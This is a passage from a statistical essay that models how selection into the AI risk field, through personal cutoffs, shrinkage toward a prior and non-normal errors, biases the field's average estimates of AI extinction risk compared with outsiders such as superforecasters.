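| Cutoff | Share entering | Entrants' bias | Entrants' average | Outsiders' bias | Outsiders' average |
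|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 0.38 | 7% | −2.41 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 50% | 1.20 | 15% | −1.20 | 1.6% |
| 20% | 15% | 2.33 | 35% | −0.41 | 3.4% |
| 63% | 1% | 4.00 | 74% | −0.04 | 4.8% |

In the bottom row, the outsiders' average estimate is too low by only 0.027σ, so a survey of them would be almost as accurate as a survey of the whole pool.

The outsiders also disagree among themselves more than the entrants do, with a standard deviation of 1.20 in the reference case. Both groups have a smaller standard deviation than the pool's 1.5, because about 43% of the pool's variance comes from the difference between the two groups' averages, which a survey of only one group would miss.

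### Does selection cut both ways?

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, gave much lower estimates of extinction risk from AI than AI experts did. In a discussion of why on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, one commenter suggested that people who overestimate the risk are more likely to become AI safety experts. Another agreed that perhaps only people with a p(doom) above 1% become safety researchers, but replied that forecasters with such estimates might already have left to work on safety, which would make the remaining forecasters' average too low.

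The reply is right about the direction. If only worried forecasters leave, the average risk estimate among those who remain must fall, by an amount that depends on the share who leave.

If the 1% cutoff is taken literally, selection shifts the average estimate of those who stay out more than that of entrants. In the reference pool, 86% of people would enter, and their estimates would centre on 7%, fairly close to the benchmark of 5%. The rest would centre on 0.5%. But this would mean that about six out of seven forecasters who had considered the risk had moved into AI safety, which is hard to believe. If 15% had left, the remaining forecasters would centre on 3.4%, and if 1% had left, on 4.8%. So the departure of worried forecasters could explain a small part of a large gap, but a tenfold gap would require most forecasters to have left.

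Some worried forecasters clearly haven't entered the AI risk field. A commenter cited Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, as forecasters with much higher estimates than the tournament's. If people above the cutoff often stay out, the remaining forecasters' average is even closer to the benchmark than the table implies.

It is also unclear how well the tournament's experts match the model's entrants. One commenter objected that the study had recruited experts on AI in general, many of whom hadn't thought much about existential risk, though the commenter later became less sure of this. Another noted that 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, which suggests that the experts were a selected group even if few worked on safety.

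The balance also applies to surveys with low response rates. A commenter in the same thread noted that only 17% of the people invited to a 2022 survey by AI Impacts had responded, and suspected that concerned people were more likely to answer. Whatever made people respond, the respondents' average must be about five times as far from the average of everyone invited as the non-respondents' average is, and in the opposite direction. The size and direction of the difference can't be determined from the response rate alone.

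### People who select themselves for low estimates

The outsiders' small error is an average over everyone who stayed out, so it doesn't apply to outsiders who chose their work because they think the risk is low, such as people who build AI because they believe it is safe. That group has an upper cutoff instead of a lower one, and its error can be as large as the entrants'.

Suppose everyone in the reference pool who puts the risk below 1% goes to work for an AI company. Those who put it above 20% join the AI risk field as before, and the rest do something else.

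| Group | Share of pool | Average estimate | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders (below 1%) | 14% | 0.5% | −2.41 | 0.65 |
| Everyone else (1% to 20%) | 71% | 4.9% | −0.03 | 0.86 |
| Entrants (above 20%) | 15% | 35% | 2.33 | 0.66 |

The builders understate the odds by a factor of about 11, and the entrants overstate them by a factor of about 10. The people in the middle are nearly right on average, but a survey of people who work on AI or its risks would not include them.

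In this example, the two selected groups read the same evidence, and their errors come from a single bell curve. Members of each group would broadly agree with one another, but the groups' averages differ by 4.7 in log-odds, about seven times the standard deviation within either group. An observer might mistakenly think the groups had seen different evidence or belonged to different schools of thought, as in the division of experts that *The Economics of p(doom)* describes.

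Averaging the two groups with equal weight gives 4.8%, but only because their cutoffs happen to be about equally far from the benchmark. If the builders' cutoff were 3%, their estimates would centre on 1.1%, and the equally weighted average would be 7%. Altman, Amodei and Musk also build AI but don't fit the example, since they have all mentioned risks well above either cutoff.

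## Entrants who allow for their own error

So far, people in the model have taken their own estimates at face value. A careful person who arrives at 28%, and knows that people who read the same evidence often end up far too high or too low, would suspect that part of her 28% is error and lower it before deciding whether to change careers. If everyone did this by the right amount, the selection bias would disappear in one sense, but the field's average could still be five times what the evidence supports.

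### How far to lower an estimate

The right adjustment depends on what she thought plausible before she formed her estimate. Suppose she expected the evidence on dangers of this sort to support a figure of about 5%. She can express this as a prior, a normal distribution over possible values of the benchmark θ, with mean μ (mu) and standard deviation τ (tau). If μ is 5% and τ is 1.5 in log-odds, she thought it 95% likely that the benchmark was between 0.3% and 51%.

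Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of each possible benchmark by the probability density of her estimate x if that benchmark were correct. Leaving out constants, the result is

e^(−(θ−μ)²/2τ²) × e^(−(x−θ)²/2σ²)

The product of two bell curves is another bell curve, whose mean is at its peak. Setting the slope of the exponent to zero gives (θ − μ)/τ² = (x − θ)/σ², and solving for θ gives

posterior mean = μ + w(x − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

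In shrinkage, an entrant keeps a fraction w of the distance between her estimate and the prior mean and discards the rest as probable error. When her estimate has very little noise, w is close to 1 and she hardly changes it. If τ and σ are both 1.5, w is one half.

Daniel and Esther, the two invented entrants, would shrink their estimates from 21% and 28% to 10% and 13%, so both would stay out. A person now needs an initial estimate above 54% to end up above the 20% cutoff.

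The pull towards the prior doesn't depend on normal distributions. Vaeth (2025), in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, proved that it occurs, and strengthens with noise, for a wide class of symmetrical, single-peaked distributions. Vaeth also cites experiments in which people who felt less certain of their reasoning responded less strongly to what they saw. This is some evidence that people shrink their estimates towards the prior, although the studies in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* suggest that they don't do so enough.

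### When the evidence supports 5%

Suppose the benchmark really is 5%, and everyone in the pool uses this prior. Half of each person's error disappears, so the shrunk estimates centre on 5% with a standard deviation of 0.75 instead of 1.5. The standardised cutoff is therefore 1.56/0.75 = 2.08, the share entering is 1.9%, and λ is 2.44. The entrants' average is

−2.94 + 0.75 × 2.44 = −1.11, or 25%

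Shrinkage cuts the number of entrants by almost seven-eighths but lowers their average estimate only from 35% to 25%. The selection bias falls only from 2.33 to 1.83 in log-odds. Shrinking has the same effect here as halving the noise, so it can't bring the entrants' average below the cutoff. The people who still enter are those whose initial estimates were so high (67% on average) that moving only half the distance toward them was enough to clear the cutoff.

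If only some people shrink their estimates to allow for their own error, the field hardly changes. In a pool where half do, those who take their estimates at face value are about eight times as likely to enter as those who shrink them. They make up 89% of the field, and the field's average risk estimate is 34%.

### All the worlds the prior allows

The prior covers many possible worlds, each with its own benchmark. The next table shows what happens in five of them when everyone shrinks.

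| Benchmark | Share entering | Entrants' average after shrinking | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07% | 23% | 3.41 |
| 5% | 1.9% | 25% | 1.83 |
| 20% | 15% | 27% | 0.39 |
| 50% | 45% | 31% | −0.82 |
| 80% | 79% | 38% | −1.89 |

Entrants overestimate the risk in worlds where the benchmark is below about 28% and underestimate it in worlds where the benchmark is above that. If every world has a pool of the same size and we combine all the entrants, the two errors cancel exactly. Shrunk estimates across all worlds have a standard deviation of √w × τ, or 1.06. The standardised cutoff is then 1.47, λ is 1.91, and the entrants' average is −2.94 + 1.06 × 1.91 = −0.92, or 29%. The benchmarks in those entrants' worlds also average 29%.

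For everyone, in every world, whose initial estimate was 60%, the shrunk estimate is by definition the average benchmark among them. The same is true of everyone who started at 70%, or at any other figure. Entry depends only on the initial estimate, so each of these groups enters whole or not at all, and the shrunk estimate of each group that enters is right on average. *Selective Inference*, a set of lecture notes by García Rasines, makes the general point that the posterior mean is unbiased whatever the selection rule, provided that each case has its own freshly drawn true value.

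Entrants can be right on average across worlds and still be wrong by a factor of five in a world where the evidence supports 5%, because worlds with a high benchmark are rare but many people enter the field in them. About 9% of worlds have a benchmark above 28%, and they contain half of all entrants, while the half of worlds with a benchmark of 5% or less contain only 3.5%. If we count every entrant once, estimates and benchmarks both average 29%. If we count every world once, however few people enter in it, the fields' estimates average 25% and the benchmarks average 5%.

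Someone deciding whether to join doesn't know which world she is in. Given her estimate, she is more likely to be in a high-benchmark world, and 29% is a fair summary of the benchmarks that people with her estimate turn out to face. But everyone who reads a survey of the real field lives in one world. If the evidence in that world supports 5%, the survey is no more accurate for them because entrants in other worlds would have estimated too low.

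Even for the whole pool, shrinkage gives the right answer only on average across worlds. In a world where the benchmark is 20%, the pool's shrunk estimates centre on 10%, halfway to the prior mean. Vaeth proved that for symmetrical, single-peaked distributions, the average shrunk estimate lies between the true value and the prior mean.

### Dawid's selection paradox

Statisticians have argued for decades about a closely related question, whether Bayesian estimates need correcting for selection. Philip Dawid wrote in 1994 that for a Bayesian "no further adjustment for selection is required" (quoted in Rasines and Young, 2020, *Bayesian Selective Inference*). A posterior distribution already uses all of the data, so it stays the same whether someone chose a quantity in advance or picked it because it looked impressive. Yet Bayesian answers often nearly match classical ones, which statisticians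 agree need correcting after selection.

Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrated Dawid's argument with simulated drug experiments. Each experiment had ten drugs, whose true effects were drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and measured with an error variance of 4. Senn picked a drug at random in 500 experiments and the drug with the highest measurement in another 500. The formula for w gives 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so a drug's true effect should average a fifth of its measured effect. The slopes of true effect against measured effect were 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners. A given measurement therefore implied the same average true effect in both groups, even though the winners' measurements were much higher.

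This works because the other nine drugs carry no information about the winner. Senn argued that if the prior is exactly right, the winner has in effect already been compared with infinitely many drugs, and nine more make no difference. Senn's later blog post, *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (2013), described a case where selection does matter. Someone takes 200 measurements of a single drug, splits them at random into ten sets of 20, and reports only the set with the highest average. A Bayesian who hears that average has to allow for how it was chosen, because the nine unreported sets measured the same drug.

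The AI risk field resembles the case of a single drug, since everyone in the pool is estimating the same benchmark. Senn's 2008 paper includes a formula for drugs that belong to a family, which covers the extreme case where all members have the same true effect. In his numerical example, the highest measurement is 3, the others average 1, the prior mean is zero and the error variance is half the prior variance. Based on the highest measurement alone, the estimated true effect is 2. If the drugs are identical, the estimate falls to 1.6 with one other measurement and to 1.01 with 99 others.

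Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, showed how two people can correctly draw different conclusions from the same number. In the paper's example, students' abilities follow a standard normal distribution, an exam measures ability with an error that has the same spread, and a college admits everyone who scores above zero. A professor at the college who meets a student with a score of 1 should predict an ability of 0.5. A high-school teacher must assess every student, however weak, but sees only passing scores, as if each student resat the exam until they passed. For a score of 1, the teacher should predict an ability of only 0.10, because even a weak student would eventually produce that score.

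An entrant is in the professor's position when she considers her own estimate. She would have seen it whether or not it cleared the cutoff, so her evidence is unfiltered and ordinary shrinkage is enough. A journalist who interviews a random member of the field is in the teacher's position, because as long as the field exists, its members have estimates above the cutoff whatever the true risk is. Suppose the entrant tells the journalist that her shrunk estimate is 25%. The journalist, who shares her prior but knows nothing about the size of the field, should conclude that the evidence supports about 5%, and both have reasoned correctly.

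Rasines and Young also object to unadjusted Bayesian answers. They simulated a case with a correct prior in which only positive measurements are reported. Averaged over the prior, 90% intervals contained the truth 90% of the time, but much less often when the true value was low. They thought most Bayesians would find this too extreme, and recommended dividing by the probability of selection, which gives the teacher's answer. That is good advice for anyone reading a filtered report, but it would be poor advice for the entrant, because she would be discarding the information that her own reading of the evidence came out high.

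### Learning from the size of the field

An entrant can do better than shrinking her estimate if she can find out what other people concluded, most simply from how many of them joined. If she thinks the benchmark is 29%, she should expect 23% of the pool to enter, or about 230 people out of 1,000. If she has only 18 colleagues, her estimate is wrong.

If people knew that the pool was 1,000, they could estimate the benchmark closely from the number of entrants. When the benchmark is 5%, there will usually be between 11 and 27 entrants, which correspond to benchmarks of about 4% and 6%. All of the entrants would then see that the evidence supports an estimate much lower than their 20% cutoff, and they would leave. If the benchmark were 50%, the people outside would learn that 45% of the pool had joined and that they should probably join too.

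This correction is weak in practice because nobody knows the size of the pool. Nineteen entrants could be 1.9% of a pool of 1,000 or 23% of a pool of about 80. An entrant who finds few colleagues may conclude that few people have looked at the evidence carefully, rather than that many have and most were unconvinced.

### The wrong prior

Shrinkage makes entrants right on average across possible worlds only if their prior matches the true distribution of those worlds. In the next table, the true distribution of benchmarks is centred on 5% with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the noise is also 1.5, but the prior people use varies.

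| Prior that people use | Share entering, all worlds | Entrants' average estimate | Average benchmark in their worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on 5%, standard deviation 1.5 (correct) | 7% | 29% | 29% |
| Centred on 5%, standard deviation 3 | 18% | 39% | 20% |
| Centred on 20%, standard deviation 1.5 | 23% | 32% | 18% |
| None (estimates taken at face value) | 23% | 46% | 18% |
| Centred on 1%, standard deviation 1.5 | 1.2% | 27% | 45% |

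If entrants use a prior that is twice as wide as it should be, their estimates still average 39% in worlds where the evidence supports 20% on average. The same happens if the prior is right but people think their estimates are twice as precise as they are, because w depends only on the ratio of τ to σ. Shrinking toward a prior centred on the cutoff never moves anyone across it, so it doesn't change who enters. If the prior is too low, entrants underestimate the risk instead. Only people with extraordinarily high initial estimates still enter after shrinking, mostly in worlds where the risk really is high, and they shrink too much.

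It is also hard to tell from the entrants' average which of these has happened. The average differs by only two percentage points between the first and last rows, although the entrants' estimates are right in one and far too low in the other.

A vague prior, which favours no value in particular, is often harmless when there is no selection. Rasines and Young point out that under selection, a very wide prior amounts to a belief that the true value is probably large, in which case the estimate would need little correction. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 quantities and used a statistical test to pick out 932 that looked interesting. With a flat prior, the 95% intervals contained the true value for 95% of all the quantities but only 65% of the interesting ones. With the correct prior, they contained it for 95% of the interesting ones too.

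Dawid made a similar point in a comment under Senn's blog post. He wrote that when people choose what to estimate after looking at the data, the answer can become enormously more sensitive to the prior, and a convenient choice may lead to conclusions "you simply should not believe".

The correct prior is hard to know. Senn drew samples of 10 and 100 true values from a normal prior and found that neither showed its shape well. Someone who claims to know the prior's mean, spread and shape claims as much knowledge as she would have from seeing the right answers to thousands of similar questions. In genetics, researchers can sometimes estimate the prior from thousands of genes measured at once. For AI risk there is one benchmark, and people disagree about which other dangers belong in the same distribution. The shrinkage argument therefore moves much of the disagreement about AI risk from the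 estimates to the prior.

### Entrepreneurs who overestimate their skill

In Hogarth and Karelaia's model of business entry, each person has her own true value, her skill, and succeeds if it exceeds a threshold. Her skill and her estimate of it both follow a standard normal distribution, with a correlation that Hogarth and Karelaia varied from 0 to 0.9. Entering costs 0.1, and a successful entrant earns the amount by which her skill exceeds the threshold. Each person enters if her expected payoff, given her estimate, is positive. They simulated 50,000 populations of 100 people for each combination of settings.

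The table gives their results for a correlation of 0.5. Overestimates are in standard deviations of skill, and a minus sign means entrants underestimated themselves.

| Who would succeed | Share entering | Entrants who fail | Entrants' overestimate | Overestimate if the pool underestimates itself by 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 69% | 78.5% | 23.5% | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Top 31% | 11.3% | 35.0% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
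| Top 16% | 1.4% | 37.5% | 1.3 | 0.8 |

In the first four columns, where the pool is unbiased, entrants overestimate themselves more when success is harder. In the two tougher markets, entrants still overestimate themselves when the pool as a whole underestimates itself by 0.9 standard deviations. In the easiest market, that much underconfidence in the pool leads entrants to underestimate themselves too.

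Better information lowers the failure rate. In the toughest market, half of the entrants fail when the correlation is 0.3, and 8% fail when it is 0.9. Over the same range, the share of people entering rises from 0.1% to 6.7%, because more people can tell that they are good enough. Errors also keep out capable people, whom nobody surveys. With a correlation of 0.5, about 15% of those who stay out of the toughest market would have succeeded in it.

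These entrepreneurs allow for error when they decide, because they calculate their expected payoff from the true relationship between estimates and skill. With a correlation of 0.5, an entrepreneur's skill is on average half her estimate. Entrants to the toughest market have estimates of about 2.6 and actual skill of about 1.3. Their properly shrunk estimates would be right on average, even in a single market, because skill differs from person to person and the entrants really are more skilled than the rest. Entrants to the AI risk field don't differ in this way, because the benchmark is the same for everyone.

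Hogarth and Karelaia's model also differs from the entry model because it gives skill and estimates the same variance, 1. If an estimate were skill plus independent noise, estimates would vary more than skill, so the errors in their model can't be independent of skill. With a correlation of 0.5, a person whose skill is 2 estimates it at 1 on average, and a person whose skill is −2 estimates it at −1. Skilled people tend to underestimate themselves and unskilled people to overestimate themselves, as though everyone had already shrunk their estimates part of the way. With additive noise and the same correlation, the estimates would be twice as spread out. The same people would enter the toughest market and the same share would fail, but the entrants' average overestimate would be 3.8 instead of 1.3. The direction of the effect in the table therefore carries over to AI risk, but the sizes don't.

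### Disappointment and rationality

According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Why Entrepreneurs Fail*, Hogarth and Karelaia's paper rediscovers a 1984 model by J. Richard Harrison and James G. March. In that model, decision makers judge several alternatives correctly on average, choose the one that looks best and are usually disappointed afterwards, an effect now known as the optimizer's curse. INSEAD Knowledge considers the 1984 model more general because it treats staying out of business as just one alternative among many.

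Marks (2013) studied the case with a threshold and called it the satisficer's curse. Lazear (2016), in *Overconfidence and Occupational Choice*, applied the same reasoning to people's estimates of how well they would perform in an occupation.

Proper shrinkage removes the disappointment on average, across many decisions with different true values. Someone who makes hundreds of investments can check this in her accounts and correct her prior if the disappointment persists. A person usually enters the AI risk field only once and gets no such feedback.

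So the members of a biased field aren't necessarily irrational. In the world where the benchmark is 5%, an entrant who has shrunk her estimate correctly has still overestimated the risk and joined when the evidence didn't justify it. But she did the best she could with what she knew, and someone who followed the same rule in every possible world would gain from it on average. *The Impact of Learning and Overconfidence on Entrepreneurial Entry and Exit* reaches a similar conclusion about business, using simulations in which fully rational entrepreneurs can look overconfident to outside observers and seem to take too long to give up.

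The bias doesn't show that entrants are rational, either. The same paper finds that, among biased entrepreneurs, those whose biases make them perform worst after entry are the most likely to enter. In the mixed pool described earlier, where half of the people shrink their estimates, about nine in ten entrants had taken a noisy estimate at face value. An entrant's presence in the field is therefore some evidence that she didn't allow for her own error. To find out whether she did, one would have to ask what her first estimate was, how reliable she thought it was, and what she would have expected before she looked at the evidence.

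## When cutoffs differ and errors are not normal

The model so far gives everyone the same 20% cutoff and normally distributed errors. Neither assumption is realistic. Pay and prospects easily changed the programmer's cutoff in the earlier example, and two people's cutoffs could differ by even more. If cutoffs vary as much as estimates do, the selection bias in the reference case falls by about 40%. The shape of the error distribution matters less, unless it is lopsided or very few people enter.

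### People with different cutoffs

Suppose each person's cutoff is c + η. Here η (eta) follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ω (omega), and is independent of the person's error. With c at 20% and ω at 1.5, about two-thirds of people have cutoffs between 5% and 53%. A person enters if θ + ε > c + η, or equivalently if

ε − η > c − θ

So a person can enter because of a large error, a low cutoff or some of each. The difference ε − η is also normal, with standard deviation s = √(σ² + ω²). The same derivation gives 1 − Φ((c−θ)/s) as the share entering and sλ((c−θ)/s) as the average of ε − η among entrants.

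Only part of that average is error. When two independent normal variables add up to a known total, each contributes on average in proportion to its variance, which is also where the shrinkage fraction w came from. The error's part is σ²/s², so

selection bias = σ²/√(σ² + ω²) × λ((c−θ)/√(σ² + ω²))

With ω at 1.5, s is 2.12. The standardised cutoff falls from 1.04 to 0.73 and λ from 1.56 to 1.32. The bias is 1.06 × 1.32 = 1.40, compared with 2.33 when everyone has the same cutoff.

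| Spread of cutoffs (ω) | Share entering | Selection bias | Entrants' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 2.33 | 35% |
| 0.75 | 18% | 1.97 | 27% |
| 1.5 | 23% | 1.40 | 18% |
| 3 | 32% | 0.75 | 10% |
| 6 | 40% | 0.35 | 7% |

The more entry depends on money, taste and luck, the less it selects on belief. When ω is 1.5, entrants' cutoffs average 6%, so entrants are as unusual for their low cutoffs as for their worry about the risk.

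People who join without regard to the risk have a similar effect. If a random tenth of the reference pool joined because the jobs were good, and everyone else used the 20% cutoff, the field's estimates would centre on 17%. But keeping people out at random doesn't reduce the bias. If employers rejected half of all applicants at random, the field would be half the size, and its estimates would centre on the same value as before.

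### Soft thresholds

When cutoffs vary, the chance of entering rises gradually with a person's estimate instead of jumping from zero to one at 20%. With ω at 1.5, the chance is 15% for someone who puts the risk at 5%, 50% for someone who puts it at 20%, and 82% for someone who puts it at 50%. *Selection-bias-adjusted inference for the bivariate normal distribution under soft-threshold sampling* (Lang, 2025) calls this soft-threshold selection and treats the single cutoff, or hard threshold, as a special case. Its supplement, *Simulation Results and Proofs*, derives the average and variance of the values selected this way, and the bias formula above is a special case of that result.

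Lang also simulated courses in which a soft threshold determined which students' scores were available. With 520 students, half of them observed, the average observed score typically missed the true average by 5.2 points. With 1,000 students it still missed by 5.1, so a bigger sample helps no more with a soft threshold than with a hard one. A correction based on the share of students observed and the skewness of their scores reduced these errors to 1.2 and 0.8 points. It worked well partly because the simulated scores were normal before selection.

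Several earlier results depend on the threshold being hard. With a single cutoff of 20%, every entrant overestimates the risk. With ω at 1.5, about 12% of entrants underestimate it, because some people have cutoffs well below 5%. Entrants also agree less. Lang's variance formula, in the notation used here, is

entrants' variance = σ²[1 − (σ²/s²) × λ(λ − α)]

where α is now (c−θ)/s. The entrants' standard deviation comes to 1.18, much closer to the pool's 1.5 than to the 0.66 that a single cutoff produces.

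When cutoffs differ, entrants' estimates cluster less tightly just above a cutoff, so their average also responds more to evidence. If the benchmark doubles from 5% to 10%, a new cohort's average rises from 18% to 25% with differing cutoffs, but only from 35% to 39% with a single cutoff.

With a single cutoff above the benchmark, better evidence reduces the noise and shrinks the field but can never bring the field's average below the cutoff. Letting cutoffs vary removes this limit, which is the largest change from the single-cutoff model.

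| Noise (σ) | Entrants' average, single cutoff | Entrants' average, ω = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 51% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 18% |
| 1 | 28% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 6% |

As the noise disappears, the 15% of people whose personal cutoffs are below 5% still enter, and they estimate the risk correctly. So the pessimistic conclusion about better evidence applies only to a field that nobody would join unless they believed the risk was high.

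### When cutoffs and estimates are related

The calculation assumes that a person's cutoff is unrelated to her error, which is doubtful. Someone whose friends already work on AI risk gives up little by joining them, and she probably also hears the most worrying arguments more often. If so, people with low cutoffs tend to have high estimates.

Economists use a general formula for such cases. Ogundimu and Hutton, in *A Sample selection model with Skew-normal distribution*, introduce it with the example of estimating what all women could earn when only those in paid work report a wage. In the entry model it becomes

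selection bias = σρλ(α)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between a person's estimate and her overall inclination to enter, ε − η. With a single cutoff the two are the same thing and ρ is 1. With independent cutoffs and ω at 1.5, ρ is 0.71. If r is the correlation between errors and cutoffs, then

ρ = (σ − rω)/√(σ² + ω² − 2rσω)

and the square root is also the new s in α = (c−θ)/s. Suppose ω is 1.5 and r is −0.5, so that worried people tend to have low cutoffs. Then ρ rises to 0.87, 27% of the pool enters and the entrants centre on 20%, slightly above the 18% for independent cutoffs. Most of the reduction from varied cutoffs remains.

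Worried people could instead have high cutoffs, as may be true of Altman, Amodei and Musk. If r is +0.5, 15% of the pool enters, and their estimates centre on 14%. With ω at 3 and r at 0.6, the most worried people have such high cutoffs that the bias changes sign, and entrants' estimates centre on 4%, slightly below the actual risk. This would require a strong link between worry and reluctance to enter, which nobody seems to have measured.

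### Logistic errors

The logistic distribution is a natural alternative to the normal distribution. It is also a symmetrical bell curve, but it has heavier tails. In its standard form, the fraction of values above a is 1/(1 + eᵃ).

The average above any cutoff is the cutoff plus the average excess over it. To find the average excess, we take the fraction of the pool above each point t, add these fractions up from the cutoff onwards, and divide by the fraction above the cutoff. This works because someone who exceeds the cutoff by 2 units counts towards the total over exactly 2 units of t. For the logistic distribution, the total is

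∫ dt/(1 + eᵗ) from a to infinity = ln(1 + e⁻ᵃ)

Dividing by 1/(1 + eᵃ) and adding the cutoff gives

average above the cutoff = a + (1 + eᵃ) ln(1 + e⁻ᵃ)

A standard logistic variable has a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81, so we divide its average by that number to compare it with the normal case. When half the pool enters, a is 0 and the entrants' average is 2 ln 2 = 1.39, or 0.76 standard deviations.

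The next table adds two other symmetric distributions. The Laplace distribution is two exponential curves placed back to back, and Student's t with five degrees of freedom has even heavier tails. Each figure is the entrants' average overestimate, in standard deviations.

| Share entering | Normal | Logistic | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.53 |
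| 10% | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.85 | 1.78 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 3.09 | 3.47 | 3.45 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 4.36 | 5.10 | 5.82 |

When 15% of the pool enters, roughly the share in the reference case, the four error shapes give almost the same result. Someone who knows the noise and the share entering can therefore use the normal formula without worrying much about the tails. If we fix the cutoff at 20% instead of fixing the share, 13% of the pool enters under logistic errors, and their estimates centre on 38% rather than 35%.

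The normal formula is poor when entry is rare. At an entry rate of 0.1% and noise of 1.5, the results under normal and Student's t errors differ by 3.7 in log-odds, a factor of about 40 in the entrants' odds. The earlier estimates of λ from the field's headcount involved similarly rare entry for the larger assumed pools, so their second decimal place means little.

Economists met the same problem when they corrected regressions on selected data with formulas that assume normal errors. In *Abnormal Selection Bias* (1983), Arthur Goldberger examined the normal correction under logistic, Laplace and Student's t distributions. He found that it did little harm when few cases were missing but substantial harm when less than about 15% of the population remained. Arabmazar and Schmidt (1982), in *An Investigation of the Robustness of the Tobit Estimator to Non-Normality*, studied the same question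 for the Tobit model, a regression for outcomes that cannot fall below some limit. Powell, in *Symmetrically Trimmed Least Squares Estimation for Tobit Models*, cited both works as evidence that such methods are "quite sensitive" to the distribution of the errors.

### Lopsided errors and opposing camps

The agreement at 15% holds for these symmetrical bell shapes but can fail when errors are lopsided. In one extreme example, errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 and an exponential upper tail, so most people slightly underestimate the risk and a few greatly overestimate it. With a cutoff of 20%, 13% of the pool enters, and their estimates centre on 53%. If we flip the distribution, so that most people slightly overestimate the risk and a few greatly underestimate it, nobody enters, because the highest possible estimate is 19%.

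Real errors are unlikely to be this lopsided, but milder skew is hard to rule out. Ogundimu and Hutton developed a correction for skewed data, and warned that assumptions about the shape of a population are generally untestable when only a selected part of it is visible. They followed the usual advice to try a range of plausible shapes that includes the normal.

The pool might also consist of two camps, as *The Economics of p(doom)* suggests. Suppose half the pool has errors centred on +1.3 and half on −1.3, with a standard deviation of 0.75 within each camp, which keeps the overall noise at 1.5. Then 18% of the pool enters, almost all of them from the worried camp, so a survey of the field would include very few people from the other camp. The entrants' estimates centre on 29%, a little below the usual 35%, because members of each camp cluster around its average and few hold extreme estimates.

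### Log-concavity

Whether a higher cutoff brings entrants closer to it depends on log-concavity. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upward. The slope of the logarithm is the proportional rate at which the density changes, so a log-concave density falls by the same or a growing proportion with each equal step into its upper tail.

The logarithm of the standard normal density is −z²/2 plus a constant, so its slope is −z. The density therefore falls at a relative rate of 100% per unit at z = 1 and 300% per unit at z = 3. An exponential density falls at a constant relative rate. A Pareto density, proportional to x^(−β−1) for x above 1, falls at a relative rate of (β+1)/x, which decreases as x grows.

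Bagnoli and Bergstrom (2004), in *Log-concave Probability and its Applications*, proved that if a density is log-concave, then as the cutoff rises, its hazard rate never falls and the average excess over the cutoff never grows. Engineers call this average excess the mean residual lifetime, meaning how much longer a machine of a given age will last on average. The normal, logistic, exponential and Laplace distributions are log-concave, but the Pareto and Student's t are not.

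| Errors | Average excess as the cutoff rises | Rise in the entrants' average when the cutoff rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Shrinks towards zero | Less than 1 |
| Exponential | Stays constant | Exactly 1 |
| Pareto (β > 1) | Grows in proportion to the cutoff | β/(β−1), which is more than 1 |

If errors follow a Pareto distribution with β = 3, the average excess over the cutoff is half the cutoff. Entrants' errors average 3 if entry requires an error of at least 2, and 6 if it requires at least 4. So an outsider can't assume that entrants' estimates are close to the cutoff, even when the cutoff is high.

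The logistic distribution falls between the normal and the exponential. Its density eventually falls at a constant proportional rate, so as the cutoff rises, the average excess shrinks toward a minimum above zero. With noise of 1.5, that minimum is 0.83 in log-odds. At a cutoff of 95%, normal errors give an average excess of only 0.34 and put the entrants' average at 96.4%, while logistic errors would put it at 97.7%.

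Bagnoli and Bergstrom also showed that cutting off part of a log-concave distribution leaves it log-concave. The same limit therefore applies to a second filter. If only the entrants with estimates above 50% give interviews, for example, raising that bar would increase the interviewees' average by no more than the bar rises.

Whether a higher cutoff reduces the average excess depends on the scale. In the reference case, raising the cutoff from 20% to 80% reduces the average excess in log-odds from 0.78 to 0.44. But for the same estimates measured as odds, the average excess increases from about 0.5 to 2.9, because lognormal odds do not have a log-concave density.

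### A few people with very noisy estimates

Errors can have heavy tails simply because some people are less reliable than others. *Heckman selection* (Lim, Ordoñez and colleagues, 2024) models selected data with a contaminated normal distribution, in which most cases come from one normal distribution and the rest from another with the same centre but a different spread.

Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1.12 for nine-tenths of the pool and three times that for the remaining tenth, which gives an overall standard deviation of 1.5. With the usual cutoff of 20%, 11% of the pool enters the field, and their estimates centre on 41%. The noisy tenth makes up 30% of these entrants. With a cutoff of 80%, 1% of the pool enters, their estimates centre on 95%, and more than 99% of them come from the noisy tenth. If the errors were normal, 0.2% would enter at that cutoff, and their estimates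 would centre on 86%.

When reliability varies, a very high bar mostly selects people whose estimates are unreliable. Such a field would look more extreme than the normal formula predicts, and its members would be worse than average at judging the risk, whereas in the basic model everyone is equally reliable.

### Which results survive

The next table shows which of the earlier results hold under each change. In the middle column, errors are still normal and cutoffs vary independently of them. In the right-hand column, there is still a single cutoff, but errors can have any continuous distribution with mean zero.

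| Result | Cutoffs vary | Errors not normal |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants overestimate on average | Yes | Yes |
| Entrants' and outsiders' total errors cancel | Yes | Yes |
| A higher cutoff raises the entrants' average | Yes | Yes |
| It does so by no more than the cutoff rises | Yes | Guaranteed if log-concave |
| More noise increases the bias | Yes | Guaranteed if log-concave |
| Entrants agree more closely than the pool | Yes, but less so | Guaranteed if log-concave |
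| With a cutoff above the benchmark, every entrant overestimates | No | Yes |
| With a cutoff above the benchmark, the bias remains however small the noise | No | Yes, while anyone enters |

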